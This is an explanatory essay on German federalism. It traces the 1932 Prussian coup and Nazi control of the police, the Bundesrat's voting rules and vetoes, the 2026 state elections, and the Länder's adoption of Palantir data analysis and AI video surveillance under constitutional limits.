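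The second power covered serious threats to public order. The judges thought such a threat obviously existed, and considered it irrelevant whether the Reich's own policies had helped to cause it. The president could therefore temporarily put Prussia's police and the rest of its executive power under Reich control. But he could not permanently dismiss Prussia's ministers, who kept the right to represent the state in its own parliament, in dealings with other Länder, and in the Reichsrat, the national chamber of the Länder. The judges reasoned that a commissioner casting Prussia's votes there would harm the other Länder.

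The ruling left Braun's cabinet with a right to speak and vote for Prussia, while the commissioners kept the offices, the staff and the police. The court also refused to review how Papen had treated the individual ministers, holding that a commissioner answered only to the president. *Reich and Prussia*, a press report from Berlin, complained that the ruling had created "three governments at once". The Reich claimed that all its measures stood, and Braun's side also declared victory. Bracher later called the judgment grotesquely ambivalent. According to The Weimar Republic's *October 1932*, the commissioners carried on as before. They kept replacing people, and a decree of 12 November led to the removal of more republican officials from the ministries.

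The State Court had taken 97 days to rule, compared with the 137 days India's Supreme Court took over the dissolution of Bihar's assembly in 2005. But by the time the State Court ruled, the Reich had replaced the officials Braun would have needed to govern. A faster ruling alone would not have kept him in office, because he had no majority, and a floor test, which has returned Indian chief ministers to office, would only have confirmed that. The judges said that Prussia's parliament could end the takeover by electing a new government, which it had failed to do since April.

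To the ministers, relying on the court had looked like a way to avoid bloodshed without giving in. The court upheld part of their case, but they had nobody to enforce that part of the ruling.

### The Prussian police under Göring

Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. Papen returned as commissioner for Prussia, and Göring took over its interior ministry as a commissioner. Papen had already overthrown the Prussian government, so Hitler did not need to do so to get control of the police. On 6 February another presidential decree removed the last powers of Braun's cabinet, and Braun went back to the State Court without success.

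Messer writes that Hitler's seizure of power rested on two offices, the Reich interior ministry and the Prussian one. Control of the Prussian police let the Nazis decide what counted as a danger to public order. The Reich had faced this problem on a smaller scale in 1930, when the Nazi Wilhelm Frick became interior minister of Thuringia and began to reshape its police for his party. The national government responded by withholding its contribution to Thuringia's police costs. In 1933 Frick became the Reich's own interior minister, so no such check remained.

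Göring replaced many of the remaining police chiefs, often with Nazis. On 17 February he ordered the police to avoid any appearance of hostility towards the SA, the SS (another Nazi force) and the Stahlhelm, a nationalist veterans' league. He told officers to use their guns against enemies of the state, promising to protect those who did and punish those who held back out of misplaced scruples.

On 22 February 1933 Göring created an auxiliary police of about 50,000 men, mostly from the SA and SS, with a smaller number from the Stahlhelm. Its official purpose was to help an overstretched force deal with left-wing violence. The Nazi government of Oldenburg had already recruited about 200 former SA men as auxiliary police in July 1932. In Prussia, Göring enlarged the police by more than half within weeks. He could do so cheaply and quickly because the party had already recruited and organised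 the men. They wore armbands over their party uniforms, and people they had fought in the street a month earlier now had to treat them as police.

The regular police still made many of the arrests. After a fire destroyed the Reichstag building on 27 February, they arrested thousands of Communists, using lists that the political police had largely drawn up before Hitler took office. An emergency decree on 28 February suspended basic rights and let the police hold people without trial. In March and April, Prussian police and their auxiliaries took about 25,000 people into "protective custody". The SA also ran its own improvised prisons, where it beat and killed opponents. Göring disbanded the auxiliary police in August, by which time the Nazis had banned or dissolved every other party.

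The decree of 28 February also allowed the Reich to take over the powers of any Land that failed to restore order. Between 5 and 10 March, Frick used it to appoint commissioners over the police in Länder that the Nazis did not yet govern, usually after the SA had staged disturbances there. Bavaria's government lost control of its police on 9 March. In October 1932 it had welcomed the State Court's ruling as proof that an emergency decree could not affect a Land's independence.

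## Germany today: the Länder and the Bundesrat

In 1932 Franz von Papen needed only the president's signature to take over Prussia and its police. Under the Basic Law, which West Germany adopted in 1949, a chancellor who wants to coerce a Land must first get the agreement of the other Länder. No Land today is as dominant as Prussia, which the Allies abolished in 1947. The largest, North Rhine-Westphalia, has about a fifth of the population.

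### Who makes the laws and who carries them out

The federation makes most laws, including those on crime, tax and immigration. The Länder legislate mainly on schools, universities, local government and policing, but they also carry out most federal laws with their own staff. A tax office in Munich belongs to Bavaria, although nearly all the law it applies is federal. Under Article 84 of the Basic Law, the Länder decide which offices do this work. The Bundestag's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, describes this power as comprehensive in principle.

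The federation therefore has few staff of its own for everyday government. It employs roughly half a million people, about a third of them soldiers. The Länder employ about two and a half million, and the municipalities, which are legally part of the Länder, employ well over one and a half million more. Roughly four-fifths of the country's police work for the Länder. The Federal Police guards borders, railways and airports, and the Federal Criminal Police Office deals mainly with terrorism and serious cross-border crime.

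For most federal laws, federal ministers can check only whether the Länder apply them lawfully. If a Land refuses to correct what the ministers regard as a breach, they can ask the Bundesrat to decide whether the Land broke the law, and the losing side can go to the Federal Constitutional Court. In a few fields, including nuclear power, federal ministers can give the Länder direct orders. North Rhine-Westphalia resisted one such order over a nuclear reactor at Kalkar, and in 1990 the court held that the Land had to obey even though it thought the order unlawful.

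### How the Bundesrat votes

The members of the Bundesrat are premiers and ministers of the Länder. They are not directly elected to it, and they vote as their cabinets have decided. Larger Länder have more votes, but not nearly in proportion to their populations. Bremen has about 700,000 people and three votes, while North Rhine-Westphalia has about 18 million people and six votes.

| Votes each | Länder | Votes together |
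|---|---|---|
| 6 | Baden-Württemberg, Bavaria, Lower Saxony, North Rhine-Westphalia | 24 |
| 5 | Hesse | 5 |
| 4 | Berlin, Brandenburg, Rhineland-Palatinate, Saxony, Saxony-Anhalt, Schleswig-Holstein, Thuringia | 28 |
| 3 | Bremen, Hamburg, Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, Saarland | 12 |

A Land must cast all its votes the same way. As the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages explain, every decision needs a majority of all 69 votes, or 35 in favour, however many Länder abstain. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against. Coalition partners in the Länder usually agree to abstain when they cannot settle on a position, so their disagreement counts against the proposal.

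Constitutional amendments need two-thirds of the Bundesrat's votes, or 46, as well as two-thirds of the Bundestag. In March 2025 an amendment that loosened the limits on government borrowing passed the Bundesrat with 53 votes. Four Länder with 16 votes between them abstained, and the amendment would have failed if Länder with another eight votes had done the same.

Consent laws need 35 votes in favour in the Bundesrat. Any other federal law takes effect unless 35 votes support an objection, so abstaining on an objection helps the federal government. The Bundestag can override an objection with a majority of its members (Bundestag data handbook, 2026). If two-thirds of the Bundesrat objected, the Bundestag needs a two-thirds majority too.

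Before objecting, the Bundesrat has to call the mediation committee, which has 16 members from each chamber and meets in private. The Bundestag votes on any changes the committee proposes before the text returns to the Bundesrat. Calling the committee also takes 35 votes. In July 2026 a motion to send back the law implementing the EU's AI regulation for fundamental revision failed, with Lower Saxony abstaining, according to Land Niedersachsen's *Abstimmungsverhalten Niedersachsens und Beschlüsse der 1067. Sitzung des Bundesrates* (2026).

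### The immigration vote of 2002

In March 2002 Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's coalition of Social Democrats (SPD) and Greens needed the Bundesrat's consent to an immigration bill. The four Länder governed only by those parties had 20 votes. Berlin, Mecklenburg-Vorpommern and Rhineland-Palatinate, where the SPD governed with other partners, brought the total to 31. The Länder governed by parties in opposition nationally also had 31 votes. Bremen, with three votes, abstained.

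That left Brandenburg's four votes, which would take the bill to exactly 35. The SPD governed there with the Christian Democrats (CDU), who opposed the bill nationally. When the chamber's president, Klaus Wowereit, called on Brandenburg, an SPD minister said yes and the CDU interior minister said no. Wowereit, a Social Democrat, then asked the premier, who said yes. Wowereit recorded four votes in favour.

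In December the Constitutional Court struck the law down because Brandenburg's members had openly disagreed, which made the state's vote invalid and left the bill without the Bundesrat's consent. The government and the opposition negotiated a different version, which passed in 2004 after mediation. A split inside one regional cabinet had delayed a national law by more than two years and led to changes in it.

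### How often the Bundesrat stops a law

Consent laws fell from 56.6% of federal laws in 1990–94 to 34.7% in 2021–25, according to the Bundestag. Much of the fall followed a constitutional reform in 2006. Before then, a federal law needed the Bundesrat's consent if it specified which Länder offices should apply it or what procedure they should follow, and about half of all consent laws needed consent for that reason alone. The federation can now usually set such rules without consent, but the Länder may depart from them.

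The Bundesrat refused consent to seven bills in 2021–25, five of which eventually became law. Its refusals and objections permanently stopped 45 bills between 1990 and 2025. Two of the three bills it stopped after 2017 concerned the Federal Police and counter-terrorism. The Bundestag overrode 48 of the 53 objections raised since 1990, and the Bundesrat raised none between 2013 and 2025.

Most of the Bundesrat's refusals concern routine legislation. On 8 May 2026 it passed a reform of private pensions, but bills on tax advisers and debt advice failed to win a majority, according to the Bavarian State Chancellery's summary, *Sitzung des Bundesrates am 8. Mai 2026* (2026).

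A federal government can also split a bill so that the contentious part does not need the Bundesrat's consent. Schröder's coalition did this with its law on same-sex partnerships. The part that created the partnerships took effect in 2001, but a supplementary bill that needed consent failed in the Bundesrat.

Some laws that matter for democracy do not need the Bundesrat's consent. Until December 2024, a Bundestag majority could have changed the number of Constitutional Court judges or the length of their terms, and overridden the Bundesrat if it objected. Both chambers then wrote these rules into the Basic Law, so changing them now takes 46 votes in the Bundesrat.

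### What the federation may do to a Land

The eternity clause, Article 79(3), protects the division of the federation into Länder and their participation in principle in lawmaking, along with human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. It does not protect any particular Land, and three Länder merged in 1952 to form Baden-Württemberg. It also does not fix the number of laws that need the Bundesrat's consent, which two-thirds majorities in both chambers could reduce much further than they did in 2006.

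Article 37 allows federal coercion. If a Land fails to carry out its duties under the Basic Law or another federal law, the federal government may, with the Bundesrat's consent, take the necessary steps to make it comply. It can send a commissioner, who may give instructions to every Land and its authorities. Legal commentators generally think a commissioner could temporarily take over some of a Land government's functions but not remove the government permanently. No federal government has used Article 37, partly because it can take a dispute with a Land to the Constitutional Court.

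Article 91 covers an imminent danger to the existence or democratic order of the federation or a Land. If the Land concerned is unwilling or unable to deal with the danger, the federal government may take command of its police and those of other Länder, and send in the Federal Police. The government does not need consent beforehand, but must end these measures when the danger has passed or the Bundesrat demands it. If the police are not strong enough, the government can use the army against organised armed insurgents under Article 87a, until the Bundestag or the Bundesrat tells it to stop.

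Abstentions help the accused Land under Article 37, because the federal government needs 35 votes before it can act. Under Article 91 they help the federal government, because opponents need 35 votes to stop a takeover that has already begun. A chancellor who wanted control of a Land's police without the Bundesrat's approval would therefore have reason to call the dispute an emergency. The Land could ask the Constitutional Court to suspend the measure, although the court might hesitate while a danger seemed real.

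Parliament votes on President's Rule in India, whereas in Germany the other regional governments vote under Articles 37 and 91. These governments have an interest in limiting a power that a later chancellor could use against them.

### Objections to the Bundesrat's veto

Land ministers belong to national parties, and their votes in the Bundesrat often follow the party line. In 1997 Länder governed only by the national opposition had 35 votes, a bare majority, and the Bundesrat stopped two tax reform bills from Helmut Kohl's government. By November 2006 Länder governed only by parties in Angela Merkel's coalition had 47 votes, enough even for a constitutional amendment. In that parliamentary term the Bundesrat refused consent once, and no bill failed. The check was weakest when the same parties governed at both levels, as in India after 2014.

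Länder governments do not always follow their national parties in the Bundesrat. In July 2000 Schröder needed 35 votes for a tax reform and could count on 23. He won 18 more from five Länder with mixed coalitions, three of which included the CDU, whose national leaders opposed the bill. The federal government had offered some of these Länder money and other concessions. Such deals make blockade less likely, but an executive set on weakening democracy could use them too.

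The objection about responsibility applies even when the chambers agree. In 2003 Schröder's government cut benefits for the long-term unemployed, and the opposition, which controlled the Bundesrat, used the mediation committee to make the rules stricter. Voters who disliked the result mostly blamed the SPD. In the 1980s the political scientist Fritz Scharpf described a further problem, which he called the joint-decision trap. Governments that share a decision tend to settle for whatever all of them can accept, and they can veto any reform that would take away their say. The 2006 reform shows that such changes are possible, though the Länder received new legislative powers in exchange for giving up some of their vetoes.

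Critics also accuse the Bundesrat of blocking necessary reforms. The 45 lost bills are few compared with the thousands that passed, but the figure leaves out bills that governments weakened or never introduced because they expected defeat. Expecting defeat helps restrain the national executive, since a chancellor has to consider the Länder before drafting a bill. It also delays good laws as well as bad ones, which is consistent with Riker's objection to federalism.

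### The state elections of 2026

Merz's federal coalition of the CDU, its Bavarian sister party (the CSU) and the SPD took office in May 2025 with few safe votes in the Bundesrat. The Bundestag counted 12 votes in Länder governed only by the coalition's parties, or 16 with Saxony, where the CDU and SPD run a minority government. Brandenburg's four votes became safer in 2026, when the SPD replaced its coalition partner with the CDU, according to ntv's *Brandenburgs Koalition sieht sich als Modell* (2026). Three Länder then held elections in September.

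In Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, the SPD premier, Manuela Schwesig, previously governed with the Left party and now governs with the Left and the Greens. She won re-election as premier on 16 November with the support of her whole coalition (Stuttgarter Zeitung, *Schwesig erneut zur Ministerpräsidentin gewählt*, 2026). Her coalition has 39 seats. The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) has 32 and is the only opposition party, because the CDU fell below the 5% threshold (Deutschlandfunk, *Ministerpräsidentin Schwesig stellt sich zur Wiederwahl*, 2026). The SPD kept the interior ministry, which commands the police.

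Saxony-Anhalt still has a caretaker government under Sven Schulze of the CDU. In the state election on 6 September, the CDU's vote share fell from 37.1% to 17.2%, while the AfD won 43.8%, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Wahl in Sachsen-Anhalt 2026* (2026). The AfD has 39 of the 83 seats. The CDU has 15, the SPD, Greens and Left have eight each, and the BSW, a small party that split from the Left, has five, as Deutschlandfunk's *AfD in Sachsen-Anhalt vorn, aber ohne Mehrheit* (2026) reported.

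Saxony-Anhalt's assembly is due to vote on 8 December on whether to make Ulrich Siegmund Germany's first AfD premier, and he is three votes short of a majority, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *So läuft die Ministerpräsidentenwahl in Sachsen-Anhalt ab* (2026). He needs 42 votes in either of the first two rounds. If he fails in both and members decide against a new election, a simple majority of the votes cast is enough in a third round, according to Südthüringen's *So läuft die Ministerpräsidentenwahl in Sachsen-Anhalt ab*.

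The BSW says it will abstain, and almost the whole CDU group plans to leave the chamber, according to Deutschlandfunk's *CDU-Fraktion will vor Ministerpräsidentenwahl Saal verlassen* (2026). In October the AfD's candidate for speaker won 48 votes in a secret ballot, four more than the AfD and BSW hold together, and other parties suspected that the extra votes came from the CDU. Leaving the chamber would prevent CDU members from secretly voting for Siegmund, which would make the first two rounds harder for him. In a third round, however, their absence would help him. He would lead by 39 to 24, whereas the vote would be tied at 39 to 39 if every CDU member stayed and voted against him.

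### How the elections change the Bundesrat

Before September the Greens were in Land governments that held 28 Bundesrat votes, so the other Länder had 41 and could pass a consent law without them. Joining the governments of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern and Berlin would raise the Greens' total to 35, as Kontext's *Grüne in Landesregierungen* (2026) calculated while Berlin's coalition was still being formed. The remaining eight Länder would then have 34 votes. If all the Länder with Green ministers abstained, a consent bill could fall one vote short of a majority even if every other Land voted for it.

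Kontext credits the Greens with using similar influence in 2019 to raise a planned carbon price from 10 to 25 euros a tonne. In September 2026 they used it to narrow the Federal Police's powers to use AI surveillance. But Green ministers govern with the CDU in some Länder and with the SPD or the Left in others, so they cannot always deliver all 35 votes.

If the AfD governed Saxony-Anhalt, the federal coalition would lose four more votes in the Bundesrat. A bill that both the Greens and the AfD opposed could get at most 30 votes, so the coalition would need at least five more from Länder with Green ministers to reach the majority of 35. If the AfD instead voted for a federal bill and its votes were needed to reach 35, the CDU and SPD would have passed a law with the help of a party they refuse to work with.

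Andreas Bovenschulte, then president of the Bundesrat, said in an interview that four votes cannot paralyse the chamber and that it had made its rules of procedure more robust, according to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Bovenschulte* (2026). A single Land has more power to obstruct where the Länder act unanimously, as in treaties among themselves and at the conference of interior ministers. Rhein-Zeitung's *Bundesratspräsident Wüst mahnt Kompromissbereitschaft an* reports that Bovenschulte's successor, Hendrik Wüst, wants a majority of Länder to be able to set common standards that no single Land can block.

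### When a Land government is the suspected threat

Saxony-Anhalt's domestic intelligence office classifies the AfD's branch there as right-wing extremist. The office is part of the Land's interior ministry, so an AfD interior minister would command both the police and the officials who monitor the party.

Article 28(3) obliges the federation to ensure that each Land's constitutional order respects basic rights, democracy and the rule of law, as the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages set out. Electing an AfD premier would not breach those requirements. To use Article 37, the federal government would need to show that the Land had failed to meet a legal obligation, such as applying a federal act or obeying a court. A forecast of what the Land might do would not satisfy the article's wording, although such a forecast was enough for India's Supreme Court in *Bommai*.

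The federal government would also need 35 votes, which it could not reach without Länder that have Green ministers. This makes the power hard for a chancellor to misuse, but also slow to use for good reason. The same rule would bind an AfD chancellor who wanted to act against Bavaria or Hamburg.

Bovenschulte warned against cutting off money to Saxony-Anhalt if an AfD government there turned repressive, arguing that Germany should not fight enemies of its constitution by abandoning the rule of law. He and Wüst both favour a joint federal-Länder working group to examine whether to seek a ban on the AfD, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Wüst zum Bundesratspräsidenten gewählt*.

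Only the Constitutional Court can ban a party, and the Bundestag, the Bundesrat or the federal government can ask it to. The Bundesrat applied in 2013 for a ban on the far-right National Democratic Party. The court refused in 2017, finding that the party opposed the constitution but was too weak to achieve its aims. The AfD's size would make it hard for the court to refuse a ban on the same grounds. But if a Land had an AfD premier, an application that took as long would leave that premier in command of the Land's police for more than three years.

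## Germany: AI tools for the police and the votes on them

A Land's interior minister commands its police and decides which software they use. Since 2017 several Länder have bought programs for automated data analysis, which combines separate police databases and searches or evaluates them. Federal governments have wanted similar tools and wider surveillance powers for the smaller forces they control. In 2021 and 2024 the Bundesrat refused consent to bills that would have given those forces new powers, and in September 2026 it approved another such bill.

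### How Palantir's software spread

In 2017 Hesse became the first Land to buy such a program, Gotham from the American company Palantir, and named its version hessenDATA. Police were already using it when the state parliament passed a law for it in 2018, according to *Automated data analysis* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court's judgment on that law.

The law's drafters argued that officers missed signs of serious crimes because Hesse's police databases were separate, each with its own users and rules. They cited the National Socialist Underground, a neo-Nazi group that murdered ten people in several Länder between 2000 and 2007 while police forces failed to connect the killings. The example only partly supports their case, because investigators spent years suspecting the victims' relatives, which better software might not have changed. The domestic intelligence offices also held some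 of the most useful information about the group, and hessenDATA uses no data from them.

hessenDATA automatically copies records from three police databases: one for law enforcement records, one for managing all police proceedings, and one for information that might help with future investigations. It also draws on telephone traffic data (including lists of the phones that connected to a particular mast), the contents of seized phones, and messages between police stations. It looks for links between people, groups, places and objects across all of these sources.

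By December 2022, 2,099 people had access to hessenDATA, most of them criminal investigators, and they used it in about 14,000 cases a year. The platform did not automatically include the databases of other Länder or the federation, but officers could request data from them and add it.

Hamburg copied most of Hesse's law in 2019 but had not used it by the time the court ruled. North Rhine-Westphalia bought Palantir's software for a system called DAR and added a legal basis to its police act in 2022. Bavaria's version, VeRA, searches across the records of separate investigations. The state's criminal police office signed a contract with Palantir in 2022, and the state parliament passed the law for regular use in 2024. In each Land, Palantir supplies the software and the police run it on their own systems.

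Bavaria's contract also lets other Länder and the federal forces buy the program without holding a tender. Nancy Faeser, then the federal interior minister, decided against this in 2023. Baden-Württemberg signed in 2025, before its parliament had changed the police act to allow the software. Critics object to depending on a foreign company with close ties to American security agencies. A Fraunhofer research institute commissioned by Bavaria examined the source code and reported finding no back doors.

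### Why the court treated analysis as a separate intrusion

German constitutional law recognises a right to informational self-determination, which means people can in principle decide who collects and uses information about them. Police who collect data for one purpose need a legal basis to use it for another. If the data came from intrusive surveillance, the court asks whether the police could lawfully collect it again, by similar means, for the new purpose. For example, police who tapped a phone in a murder case could not use the recordings to investigate shoplifting.

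On 16 February 2023 the judges held that these rules may not be enough when software does the analysis. The rules dated from a time when people did most of the reviewing and linking of records, and there were "practical limits on the amount of work that could be done". Software removes those limits. By linking large databases and treating correlations as clues, it can produce something close to a full profile of a person, which no officer could have assembled by hand. The judges therefore treated the analysis as a further intrusion, separate from the original collection of the data.

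The judges accepted that the police had a legitimate reason to use automated data analysis. Hesse's government told them that investigators of terrorism and organised crime face growing amounts of data in many formats, which a conventional search cannot handle in time. The judges agreed that automated analysis could produce information that less intrusive methods could not produce as effectively.

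How strict a law has to be depends on what it lets the software do. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's summary, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), lists what makes an analysis more intrusive: deeper findings about people, a higher risk of error or discrimination, and links that are difficult to retrace.

| What the law lets the software do | What the law must require |
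|---|---|
| Build detailed profiles, or expose uninvolved people to investigation | At least an identifiable danger to life, limb, liberty or something equally important |
| Analyse data less intrusively | An identifiable danger to interests of considerable weight, or weaker grounds if the interests are especially important |
| Find only what officers could realistically have found more slowly without it | Respect for the purposes for which the police collected the data, which may be enough |

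An identifiable danger exists when specific facts point to a particular threat, even if the harm is not yet imminent. A general aim of preventing crime does not meet this standard.

The Hesse and Hamburg laws put almost no limits on the data or the methods, so the strictest requirement applied to both. The judges wrote that the police could create comprehensive profiles of people and groups "with just one click", and that the software might wrongly mark people as suspects because their names appeared in an old file. The wording also permitted self-learning AI and predictions of how dangerous a person was. Hamburg had tried to rule this out by writing "data interpretation" instead of "data analysis", but the judges found this too vague. They judged the laws by what they allowed, even though the technology for unlimited analysis did not yet exist.

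The court struck down Hamburg's power to use the software to prevent crime. It let Hesse keep its equivalent until 30 September 2023 at the latest, on strict conditions. Officers had to suspect that someone had committed a particularly serious offence and expect similar ones that would endanger lives or the state. They had to justify each search in writing and leave out data from wiretaps, phone traffic records, undercover officers and informants.

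The ruling covered about 12,000 of Hesse's 14,000 cases a year. The other 2,000 relied on a separate power to avert dangers, which the court left in place. The court did not decide whether the laws had adequate safeguards for self-learning systems, because the people who brought the case had not argued this issue in enough detail.

Both sides found support in the judgment. The BDK, a detectives' union, said the ruling confirmed that police may use automated analysis to prevent serious crime. In May 2023 the Datenschutzkonferenz, which brings together the federal and Länder data protection authorities, published *Verfassungsrechtliche Anforderungen bei automatisierter Datenanalyse durch Polizei und Nachrichtendienste beachten!* (2023) to remind police and intelligence services of the ruling's limits.

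Legislatures took the ruling as a guide to what they could permit. *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle 2026) describes a wave of federal and Land bills since then. It also notes that the court had already reviewed the security agencies' data powers in almost three dozen decisions, usually asking for improvements instead of rejecting a method outright. Two of the new laws already face constitutional complaints.

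### The Bundesrat's refusal in October 2024

In August 2024 an Islamist killed three people with a knife at a festival in Solingen, in North Rhine-Westphalia. Chancellor Olaf Scholz's coalition of SPD, Greens and the liberal FDP responded with a "security package" of two laws. One dealt mainly with asylum and weapons, and the other gave new investigative powers to the Federal Police, the Federal Criminal Police Office and prosecutors. The draft, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verbesserung der Terrorismusbekämpfung* (Table.Briefings, 2024), would have let the Federal Criminal Police Office compare biometric data, such as a suspect's face, with public data from the internet.

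Members of the coalition narrowed these powers in the Bundestag. The liberal FDP group's *Infopapier zu den Änderungen im Sicherheitspaket* (2024) lists a ban on passing data to third parties during automated analysis, protection for witnesses from biometric matching, and an independent evaluation. Khan, a Green member, wrote in *Persönliche Erklärung zum Sicherheitspaket* that investigators could use the powers only for the most serious crimes, such as murder, and that the federal data protection commissioner would have a say in the detailed rules.

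Both laws reached the Bundesrat on 18 October, the day the Bundestag passed them. The asylum and weapons law went through because Bavaria could not find a majority to call the mediation committee. The other law needed the Bundesrat's consent. The chamber's formal decision, *Gesetz zur Verbesserung der Terrorismusbekämpfung* (2024), refers to the article of the Basic Law that lets the federation use its Criminal Police Office against international terrorism. Laws based on that article always need consent, which protects the Länder against a federal force that might take over their work.

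Bavaria voted no because it thought the law too weak. The Bayerische Staatskanzlei's *Sitzung des Bundesrates am 18. Oktober 2024* (2024) quotes a Bavarian minister calling the package an "insecurity package" of watered-down compromises. In its motion in the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Verbesserung der inneren Sicherheit und des Asylsystems* (2024), Bavaria complained that the coalition had diluted some sensible proposals. It asked for live facial recognition in public places under a uniform federal law, and for a change to the code of criminal procedure so that police could use VeRA to solve crimes as well as prevent them.

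Berlin, where the CDU governed with the SPD, helped defeat the law by abstaining, according to Land Berlin's *Ergebnisliste mit Abstimmungsverhalten des Landes Berlin* (2024).

In *Wir lassen weitere Schritte folgen* (2024), the FDP blamed the Länder led by the CDU and CSU. The vote count supports this, since Länder without CDU or CSU ministers had 26 votes between them and the law needed at least nine more. Some of the 26 may not have been certain either, because the Left party governed in three of those Länder and had opposed the package as too harsh.

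Some Länder with Greens in government also wanted more than the federal coalition offered. North Rhine-Westphalia, Baden-Württemberg and Schleswig-Holstein, all run by the CDU and Greens, had put forward their own counter-terrorism motion. The Bundesrat's interior committee recommended adding a call for a legal basis for facial recognition, according to a committee paper (Bundesrat, 2024). The chamber sent the motion back to its committees.

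Bavaria and its allies therefore stopped a law whose powers they mostly wanted to extend. Scholz's coalition collapsed less than three weeks later, and the federal police forces went without the new powers. Anyone worried about surveillance could welcome the result, but it came from a party dispute over how much more power to grant, so the next Bundestag was able to satisfy the objectors by going further.

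### The Federal Police Act of 2026

The Federal Police still worked largely under a 1994 act. A reform under Angela Merkel failed in the Bundesrat in the summer of 2021, when the Greens, who opposed it nationally, sat in most Land governments. Scholz's coalition also failed to complete a reform. Merz's coalition of CDU, CSU and SPD took it up again, partly to comply with a 2016 Constitutional Court ruling that limited covert surveillance.

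The coalition then used the reform to add new powers. It presented them only three days before the Bundestag voted in July 2026, which left no time to consult experts, according to *Der Bundestag hat das Zeitalter der automatisierten Überwachung eingeläutet*, an article on the digital rights news site Netzpolitik. taz's *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* reported that the coalition parties voted for the bill, the Greens and the Left voted against it, and the AfD abstained.

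The act lets the Federal Police use AI to analyse video for movements that suggest a crime, such as someone swinging a fist or drawing a knife, and to spot a helpless person falling onto the tracks. Officers may also compare faces in live footage with a photograph, but only to avert an urgent danger to someone's life, for example when a child has been abducted, or to the existence or security of the federation or a Land. The act also covers drones, the monitoring of phones and messages, and random checks in zones where weapons are banned.

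The Bundestag had to vote again because in July it had mistakenly approved the act with only a majority of those present, when the act required a majority of all members, or 316 votes. It passed with that majority on the morning of 25 September, and the Bundesrat consented a few hours later, according to ZDFheute's *Die Bundespolizei darf jetzt KI und Gesichtserkennung nutzen*. The government's reason for the act was that more than 50,000 officers needed powers suited to an age of chat groups and social media, according to the Bundesrat's announcement, reprinted in Mittelrhein-Tageblatt's *Bundesrat stimmt Reform des Bundespolizeigesetzes zu* (2026).

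Merz's coalition was far short of a majority in the Bundesrat, so it also needed the votes of Länder with mixed governments. The CDU and CSU had more reason to agree than in 2024, because they now led the federal government and the act allowed live facial recognition, which Bavaria had asked for. Since both had changed, comparing the two votes cannot show whether party loyalty or the content of the law mattered more.

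The act leaves the Länder one safeguard over their own police work. The Federal Police can take over the investigation of crimes at stations and other places where they are responsible that a Land's police would normally investigate, but only if the Land's authorities want them to.

### The bills on data analysis and internet search

Separate bills would give the Federal Police and the Federal Criminal Police Office the tools they failed to get in 2024. The Bundestag held the first reading, the debate before committees examine a bill, in the same week of July 2026 as its first vote on the Federal Police Act. The bills would let officers search the internet for a person's face or voice, and use AI to join and analyse large collections of police data. Netzpolitik describes the result as a huge database that can identify suspects by itself, and argues that such powers treat everybody as a suspect.

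Stefanie Hubig, the SPD justice minister, calls the planned powers clearly limited tools that adapt security to this century. A CDU member of the Bundestag has spoken of a "Germany 2.0" in domestic security. Jennissen, a critic of the powers, reports both remarks in CILIP, a journal on policing and civil rights, and thinks the CDU member's description is more accurate.

Giving the Federal Criminal Police Office powers to fight terrorism would again require the Bundesrat's consent. Länder with Green ministers may by then have enough votes to stop the bills, but the Greens have not always resisted these tools, as Baden-Württemberg adopted Palantir's software under a Green premier.

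### What the cameras have found

Several Länder had already been testing the technology that the Federal Police Act brings to stations. In Mannheim and on the Hansaplatz, a square in Hamburg, police use software from another Fraunhofer institute. The software analyses how people move their limbs and looks for hitting, kicking or choking. It alerts an officer, who watches the scene again and decides whether to send a patrol.

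Jennissen reports that police judged only 11 of more than 1,400 alerts relevant, and that these led to one criminal case. He does not say which of the two sites the figures come from, and they do not show how many attacks the software missed. He considers the project a failure even by the police's own records, which he calls one-sided and badly kept.

Interior ministries hope to need fewer staff because one system can watch many cameras at once. That will work only if the systems raise far fewer false alarms than Jennissen reports. Hamburg's data protection commissioner saw no need for a special law because he considered the software at most a useful assistant and not substantially more intrusive than ordinary video surveillance. Jennissen counters with a 2018 Constitutional Court decision that automatically checking a number plate interferes with the driver's rights even if the system deletes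 the data immediately.

Hesse has gone further with facial recognition. Since July 2025, cameras in the district around Frankfurt's main station have compared passers-by with a database of wanted and missing people. Two police stations joined in spring 2026. About 500,000 people use the main station every day, but the only match Jennissen knew of led police to a teenager who had not returned to a psychiatric hospital. Finding her may have mattered a lot to her family, but one publicly known match is little evidence that the system makes the district safer. Doña Carmen, an association that campaigns for sex workers' rights, has sued and wants the case to reach the Constitutional Court.

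The European Union's AI regulation allows police to use live facial recognition only under narrow conditions. Jennissen argues that Hesse's law lacks some of the supervision and reporting that the regulation requires.

### Did sixteen police forces slow adoption?

The Länder delayed new powers for the federal police forces for years by refusing them in the Bundesrat in 2021 and 2024. No federal minister could order a Land to buy Palantir's software or hand over the records it had stored there. A single national police force could have installed one system in every station with one decision. According to Jennissen, Saarland, Bremen and Mecklenburg-Vorpommern have largely stayed out of the rush to give police AI tools.

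But sixteen interior ministries also gave suppliers sixteen possible first customers. Hesse bought the software without waiting for the rest of the country, Hamburg copied Hesse's law, and Bavaria negotiated a contract that others could join. Behaviour detection has spread in a similar way. Berlin planned to install a system at Kottbusser Tor, a busy square, in the summer of 2026, and Baden-Württemberg wants to extend the Mannheim model to other cities. Saxony's new police act took effect on 1 August 2026, and Lower Saxony, Schleswig-Holstein and Thuringia are planning to allow such systems too.

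The heads of all the Länder governments agreed in October 2025 to push for more technical capabilities. The Ministerpräsidentenkonferenz's *Sicherheitspaket für Deutschland* (2025) cites targeted attacks, threats from abroad, domestic violence and child abuse. These are serious crimes, and voters may reasonably ask why their Land lacks a tool that a neighbouring police force uses. The day after an attack on Berlin's Pride celebrations on 25 July 2026, politicians called for more powers, although many Länder and the federation had already proposed or passed them.

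Adoption by a few Länder made the AI tools familiar enough for a national law, and that law may now persuade the Länder that hesitated. Alexander Throm, the CDU's spokesman on domestic policy in the Bundestag, said that the Federal Police Act would set the standard for the Länder.

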